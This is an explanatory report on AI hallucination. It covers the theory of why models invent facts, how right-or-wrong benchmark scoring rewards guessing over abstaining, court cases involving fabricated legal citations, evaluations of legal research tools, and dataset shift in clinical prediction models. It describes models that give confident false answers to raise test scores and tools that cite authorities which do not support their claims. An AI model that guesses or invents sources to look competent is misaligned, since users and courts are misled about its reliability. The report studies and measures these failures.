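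A model can make errors of this kind even if its training data contains no false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the second paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

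They start from an easier task than writing, which is to tell true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible falsehoods, and sort it by how probable the model finds each one. Under certain conditions, the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate at sorting:

$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}.$$

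The main conditions are that false answers far outnumber true ones and that the model is weakly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match on average how often they occur. If the model has no information about a set of facts, it can sort true statements from false ones no better than chance. It then misclassifies half of them, and nearly everything it writes about those facts will be false.

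Birthdays illustrate how often a model can be expected to invent facts. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next fact will be new at roughly the share of facts in the sample that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur once, about 20% of the birthdays the model is asked for will be ones it has never seen. Text of this kind normally gives a date, so a model that imitates it will give one too, and it will be right about one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model at this stage to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

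Court decisions are less arbitrary than birthdays, but the comparison suggests that invented cases should be most common on points of law that few documents discuss. A leading Supreme Court decision appears in thousands of documents, whereas a ruling on how a bankruptcy affects the time limit in an aviation treaty may appear in very few or may not exist. In Mata, Avianca said the brief cited no existing decision in support of the argument. The useful answer to Schwartz's request would probably have been that ChatGPT could not identify one.

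The result applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers train a model further before they release it, and this can teach it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program never hallucinates if it answers only from a fixed list and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, although it would be of little use for legal research.

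### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Released models still guess, even if they can learn to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero.

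If a model can answer 70 of 100 test questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30, it scores 70 by abstaining on those 30. If it guesses instead, its expected score rises to 76, but it also gives 24 false answers on average, which the test doesn't penalize. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the one that guesses.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, tell the model what it is, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

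$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% confident gains on average by answering, since $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$. At 60% it would lose, since $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. In the example above, the model that guesses would drop from 76 points to 4, because its 24 wrong answers now cost 72. The model that abstains would still have 70.

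Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, including the software benchmark SWE-bench, marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit for it, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want those benchmarks to penalize wrong answers.

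The argument shows what a test taker should do to maximise its score, but not how much benchmark scoring shaped any actual model. Developers also use training methods that reduce hallucination, as the paper acknowledges, and a survey of scoring rules can't establish which influence is stronger. Better evidence would come from training the same model with and without the penalty, then counting the invented citations in its legal work.

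The account also fits some failures better than others. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his side, and a model trained to be helpful might comply for that reason alone, even if every benchmark had penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors that contradict the outside world from errors that contradict the user's prompt, and the New Mexico brief may contain the second kind. If Aarons gave ChatGPT the trial transcript, the witnesses' names were in its prompt, so it did not lack the information. A model can also apply a confidence threshold only if its confidence is roughly accurate. OpenAI's measurements, which the paper reprints, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the final stage of training and less so after it.

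Choosing the penalty is hard as well. If a false answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be $t = c/(1+c)$. A fake case in a filed brief might be 50 times as bad as a real one is useful, so the model should stay silent unless it is 98% sure. But if the lawyer looks up every citation anyway, a fake one wastes a minute, and a lead that is 60% likely to be right is worth having. Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can match the harm in every application, so they would state the threshold openly and let it vary. Their scheme also penalizes every wrong answer equally, so it would not distinguish an incorrect page number from an invented witness.

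None of these objections shows that a system with a good test score will be reliable in use. Whatever causes hallucination, a test that gives the same mark to an invented case and a blank answer cannot show how often a system invents cases.

### What the court database can and cannot count

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out allegations the court did not take up, apart from a few Charlotin includes at his discretion. Some entries record a fine, but many record only a warning.

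The list grew from 149 decisions in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on the database's page in October 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest total as 2,334.

| Date | Decisions listed |
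|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 690 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Vaquill AI also downloaded the data and counted the US entries. Of 1,492 decisions, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved others, such as expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. Decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Some of this growth might come from better searching, since Charlotin began collecting only in 2025. But eDiscovery Today points out that better searching should also have found many more decisions from earlier years.

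The numbers have recently fallen. Robert gives worldwide figures of 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. Meanwhile, the use of AI in legal work has probably grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings involve AI and fewer lead to a decision about hallucination, the tools or the checking may well have improved.

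The fall may be smaller than it looks, however, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 for 2026, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database had only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin was then seeing five or six new cases a day, so the rest of that month would explain fewer than 100 of the 254 added. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

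The errors may also be shifting to kinds that courts notice less often. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, new entries in the database could fall faster than the number of defective filings. Research tools that search real case law would have the same effect, since they mainly prevent fabricated cases.

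None of these figures is an error rate. The number of decisions in the database, $C$, depends on three other numbers:

$$C = N \times r \times d.$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, $r$ is the share of them that contain hallucinated material, and $d$ is the chance that someone notices the material and the court writes about it. Only $C$ is known. If courts wrote about half of the affected filings, the 376 decisions in the third quarter of 2026 would imply 752 such filings. If they wrote about one in a hundred, there would be 37,600.

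Nobody knows $N$ either, partly because some people use AI without setting out to. A senior crown prosecutor in Britain cited an imaginary case in the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer that appeared during a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides an earlier count of about 955 US decisions by the 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, and gets one in about 41,000. Clio says the true figure is almost certainly higher because some errors escape notice. The denominator is a bigger problem, because it includes every case in which nobody used AI and presumably many in which nobody cited a precedent.

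For the same reasons, the database can't show whether lawyers or people representing themselves are more careful. People representing themselves account for more entries, but that could mean that more of them use AI, that they check less, or that judges and opposing lawyers examine their filings more closely. The database can't be used to rank the tools either, because 466 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified".

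Researchers have come closer to a rate for scientific papers, where they can check the references without waiting for someone to complain. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the citations in 2025 were hallucinated. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A court system could similarly check every citation in a random sample of filings. That would remove $d$ from the equation and give the share of filings with an invented case. To get the error rate of AI-assisted filings, the court system would also have to find out which filings had used AI.

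## Legal research tools that cite real sources and still err

Legal publishers sell AI research tools that search a database of real law before they answer. The search should prevent most invented cases, but not misdescriptions of real ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Charlotin's database can't show how often the publishers' tools fail, so researchers have had to test them directly.

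### How retrieval works and where it fails

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own answers from what it retained in training, like a student in a closed-book exam. RAG makes the exam open-book:

1. The system converts the lawyer's question into a form it can search with, often a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It ranks the documents in its database by their similarity to the question and keeps the best matches.
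3. It adds text from those documents to the model's prompt, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the system links it to the sources.

A legal research tool can retrieve the wrong document because similar wording doesn't make a source legally relevant. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Finding the right source can also take legal reasoning. Another question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

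A document can also be on the right subject but have no legal force. The text of a decision stays the same after a later court overrules it, so searching the text alone won't reveal that it is out of date. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case, which left the reader without the source that would have exposed the error. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and suppresses those that Westlaw has flagged as bad law.

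The model can misread a good source, for example by mistaking one side's argument for the court's decision. And if the search has missed the right case, the model should say that it found nothing suitable. Demir tested whether models do this, using 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. Each came with five descriptions of what a cited case had decided, and the model had to pick the right one. Demir then added the option "none of these" to every question and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the right description with a similar one from another case. Six LLMs, most of them low-cost models available in October 2026, still picked a description in 38 to 86% of the questions where none was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which made this mistake least often, had scored 88% on the original version, where the right answer was always present.

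Demir used low reasoning settings and no search tool, so commercial products may do better. Gemini's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a second model of a different type agreed.

### Correct answers and supported answers

An answer is correct if it states the law accurately and, separately, it is grounded if the source it cites supports what it says. The table gives four possible answers to the question "Does the US Constitution protect a right to same-sex marriage?"

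| | Source supports the answer | Source does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that recognised the right | "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning |
| **Incorrect** | "No", citing *DeBoer v. Snyder*, a 2014 appeals court decision that *Obergefell* reversed | "No", citing *Obergefell* |

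The examples in the top row come from Magesh and colleagues. A "yes" that cites *Miranda* would do little harm to someone who only wants to know the law, but it could embarrass a lawyer who files it. The "no" that cites *DeBoer* would pass a check that only compares the answer with its source, because that court did uphold bans on same-sex marriage. Computer scientists often call such an answer "grounded", but Magesh and colleagues also require the source to be valid and applicable. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should ask whether an authority supports a claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court.

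### The Stanford and Yale study

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Ask Practical Law AI searched only practical guidance written by Thomson Reuters lawyers, while the other two also searched cases and statutes.

The researchers preregistered their 202 questions, which means that they put them on record before running the tests. They could not then quietly drop questions that the tools happened to answer well. The questions were of four types:

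- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, for example because courts disagree or a later court has overturned a case.
- 22 questions with a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel.
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

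Legal experts marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and grounded, and as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support a key claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A fourth marker, who had not seen the original marks, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
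|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. GPT-4, run without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the three. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

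Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and an answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26% with 350-word answers. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the difference between the two tools.

The tools tended to fail at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. All three tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises, so agreeing with a mistaken user was not the main problem.

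In one answer, Lexis+ AI wrongly said that if a driver fails to produce identification, California police may search parts of the car where the driver could have hidden a wallet. It relied on a decision called *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case, but it overturned *Arturo D.* A lawyer who checked only that *Lopez* existed and was still good law would have missed the error.

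In one error by Westlaw's tool, the search found the right passage, but the model presented a party's statement as a court ruling. The tool answered that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the things they made in the online world Second Life. In the passage, the court was describing an announcement by Linden, the company being sued.

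Magesh and colleagues wanted to find out whether RAG had solved hallucination, as vendors had suggested. They deliberately chose difficult questions and don't present their figures as the error rate in everyday legal work.

### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool to "nearly zero". The LexisNexis claim may be true if it means only that each link leads to a real document, but the *Lopez* citation also meets that standard. After the tests, LexisNexis released a new version and said it was promising real linked citations and "not perfection".

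Both companies disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower hallucination rate. LLRX quotes commentary pointing out that the vendors had not published their internal data, so nobody outside could check whether they had used easier questions or a narrower definition.

Critics had a stronger objection, that the first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, the Thomson Reuters product designed for general legal research. The objection was fair, but the researchers replied that the company had refused them access three times. Thomson Reuters then let them test the product, which LawSites reported "did not fare well". Its hallucination rate was twice that of Lexis+ AI, so including it made the company's results look worse.

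### Tests of newer products

The 2024 results predate the tools lawyers can buy now. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August, according to LLRX. In its *ai legal research comparison for small law firms*, Thomson Reuters now markets CoCounsel Legal as "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which implies high standards but doesn't specify an error rate.

A more recent study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), covers the narrower task of finding which US states have a particular law. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to test the survey tools in Westlaw and in Lexis+ AI with Protégé. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and the LexisNexis tool 64%.

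Westlaw's tool answered yes too often. When asked which states can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it wrongly listed 20 states as allowing this, in some cases because it had misread laws about child support. The LexisNexis tool had the opposite problem and found only 29% of the laws it should have found. On 24 questions, half its answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and the tool's accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

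The answer key had errors too. Government lawyers spent more than six months compiling it but missed at least 135 provisions. STARA, a research tool that some of the study's authors helped build, found them. Counting those answers as right raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. But 135 answers are about 8% of the test, so correcting them could not have raised either tool's score by more than about 8 points, and STARA would have stayed well ahead. The low commercial scores therefore don't mean that RAG can't do this job.

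### United States v. Farris

John Farris pleaded guilty to drug crimes in Kentucky and appealed the longer sentence he received for his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the appeal brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it in October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

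In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found three false quotations in a brief by the lawyer, Howe, all attributed to real authorities. The brief also misdescribed two real cases. It cited *United States v. Washington* as reversing an increased sentence, but the court in that case had upheld the sentence. It used *United States v. Anthony* to argue that a defendant had not directed anyone, although the defendant in that case had conceded the point. Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly.

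The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The court warned that lawyers must understand the risks of tools even from trusted providers, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues.

The case shows that CoCounsel, a professional product released after the 2024 tests, can make such errors, but one case can't show how often. Demir describes a similar later dispute, the October 2026 New York case *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

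### The Vals AI study

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a much more favourable result in its *VLAIR* report on legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of everyday private practice, with model answers. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any resources except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

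Accuracy counted for half the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, according to LawSites, the AI products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers 71%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, but its sources scored 6 points lower on average. The AI products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 of the 200 questions.

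Lawyers did better than the AI products on some questions that depended on context. One asked about a California law on a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised these as securities terms and got full marks. The AI products either treated it as a property question or failed to find the right provision, and scored between 3% and 80%. All participants struggled with the one question that required a survey of all fifty states. The Westlaw and LexisNexis tools later did badly on the same kind of task.

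The largest vendors are missing from the results. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex, maker of Vincent AI, withdrew before publication. vLex said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, which could raise the average published score if weak performers are more likely to leave. Vals AI also had a commercial relationship with at least one participant, though the blind marking reduces the risk of favouritism.

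### How both studies can be right

The two studies tested different products more than a year apart, so some of the difference in their results may be real progress. The questions also differed. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult points of law and included false premises, while Vals AI asked everyday questions and told each participant where to search, for example in federal case law.

The scoring matters at least as much. Suppose an answer is entirely correct and well presented, and cites the expected case, but also cites a case that doesn't support it. Under the Vals AI rules it could get full marks for accuracy and presentation and one of the three points for sources:

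$$0.5 \times \frac{3}{3} + 0.4 \times \frac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times \frac{2}{2} \approx 0.73.$$

That is higher than the lawyers' average of 69%. Magesh and colleagues would count the same answer as hallucinated if the unsupported citation was for a key claim. A tool that made this mistake every time could therefore beat the lawyers in one study and have a hallucination rate of 100% in the other.

The two studies also used different comparison groups. Magesh and colleagues compared the tools with GPT-4 and had no human group, so their study can't show whether lawyers would have done better. The lawyers in the Vals AI study lost marks partly because their short answers left out details in the model answer. They scored 18% on a question about the Federal Trade Commission's power over nonprofit organisations, where they cited the basic rule but didn't properly explain the exceptions. They still received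 fewer zeros overall than the AI products, whose zeros came partly from technical failures or a failure to find sources. A firm that plans to edit every answer might reasonably care most about the average score, while a firm that plans to rely on the citations needs to know how often they fail to support the text. Neither study measured that rate for both lawyers and AI tools on the same questions.

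## Clinical systems on real patient records

A medical AI system can look for the same disease in use as it did in testing and still do worse, because the records it reads are different. Dataset shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a system and the data it meets in use. Let $x$ be what a patient's record contains and $y$ whether the patient has the disease. A test score carries over safely only if the two occur together in much the same way in both places:

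$$P_{\text{test}}(x, y) \approx P_{\text{use}}(x, y).$$

In medicine this condition can fail in at least four ways:

- The patients differ. A specialist hospital sees sicker people than a community clinic, and a disease may be common in one and rare in the other.
- Staff record things differently. One hospital gets a blood test result within an hour of arrival and another takes longer, or the two bill for the same illness under different codes.
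- The equipment differs. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a report that handheld cameras, used without eye drops to widen the pupil, cut the share of usable eye photographs by about 20%.
- The record contains clues that exist only because a doctor already suspects the disease.

A model can learn to rely on unreliable clues within a single hospital. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, so a model trained on past records can learn that patients on antibiotics often have sepsis. But a warning is most useful before anyone has ordered the antibiotics, when that clue is missing.

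### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells the records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100, built on pooled data from three health care organisations. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

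Michigan's own researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the totals in this table and the number of missed patients, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
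| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. An alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 6.6%, the average for all stays, to 12.1%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%.

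Accuracy alone would have hidden all this. The model was right for 80% of the stays, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right for 93%.

The PPV also depends on how common the disease is. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert) and $\pi$ the share of patients who have sepsis, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

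At Michigan, $s$ was 0.33, $c$ was 0.83 and $\pi$ was 0.066, which gives the 12% PPV above. In a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 4%, so staff would get about 25 alerts for each real case instead of eight.

Most of the correct alerts were for patients who got antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 were for patients whose treatment was late, so the model found one such patient for every 38 alerts.

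The drop from Epic's figures to Michigan's comes partly from different definitions of sepsis, not only from dataset shift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. He objected that Epic had trained the model to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them, although clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

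### Alerts that come after the doctor's suspicion

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model relied on doctors' own suspicions. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

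| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks impressive, but it includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis. In the last row, where a warning could have given the doctor new information, the model did no better than chance.

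Some of that drop occurred because a record contains less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on file when a clinician first acted, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. So Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the difficulty of predicting earlier also accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, the remaining 0.06 came from its use of clinicians' decisions. This is only a rough division because the two models differ in other ways.

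The first version did badly elsewhere too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

### What the second version fixed

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different method, based on decision trees. Each hospital can also tune it on its own past patients, which addresses dataset shift. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. For each health system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

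| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | PPV at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old version at all four. On the same visits, the old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and PPVs between 7% and 14%. The new version also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis.

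The differences between the hospitals are still large. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because a score of 37 doesn't mean the same thing at both hospitals. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Wong and colleagues suggest the model does better with patients who arrive with sepsis than with those who develop it in hospital, whose cases tend to be more complicated.

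Blood tests also affected the results. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model flagged about 42% ($0.6 \times 0.7$) of Michigan's cases in advance instead of 60%.

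Some alerts may also have been counted as correct partly because they changed what clinicians did. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection, and an alert may prompt those orders. But the rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the new version without showing clinicians its scores. It scored patients during 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. For the same scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. With the definition used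 to train the model, a threshold that caught 82% of cases had a PPV of 11%.

The choice of patients changed the result even more. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. Giving them low scores can raise a model's AUC considerably. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A hospital that mainly wants warnings about admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

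Results also depend on whether performance is measured per patient or per prediction. Most of these studies use each patient's highest score during the stay, but a nurse sees one score at a time. At Tufts, the new version had an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and its PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

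The new version is clearly better, but hospitals have been slow to adopt it. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using it in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the old one. None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives, which would require a different kind of trial.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not treated early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away, and the results can take ten weeks. Google built a system that can grade a photograph in under ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that, on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the system caught 97% of the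 cases that needed a referral, while human graders caught 74%. The system raised slightly more false alarms than the graders did. All the photographs in that test were clear enough to grade.

Google then put the system into 11 Thai clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses using it over eight months for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. It was designed to reject blurred images because a guess from one could be wrong. But the clinics had to send those patients to a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also needed to upload each photograph,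 and some clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

The laboratory figure of 97% could be correct and still overstate what such a programme achieves. Suppose 1,000 people with the disease come for screening and the system rejects the photographs of 210. It catches 97% of the other 790, or 766 people. If all 210 go to the specialist, the programme finds up to 976 of the 1,000. If only half of them go, it finds up to 871. Attendance depends on bus fares and time off work, which no test on stored photographs can measure.

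Some of this was easy to improve. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs along with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The system also had successes in the clinics. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with the tool.

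A later study in Thailand tested the system on patients as they came in for screening and found a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease. A comment published with it, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), noted that slow internet connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions. Google has since licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India (Hagen, *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*).

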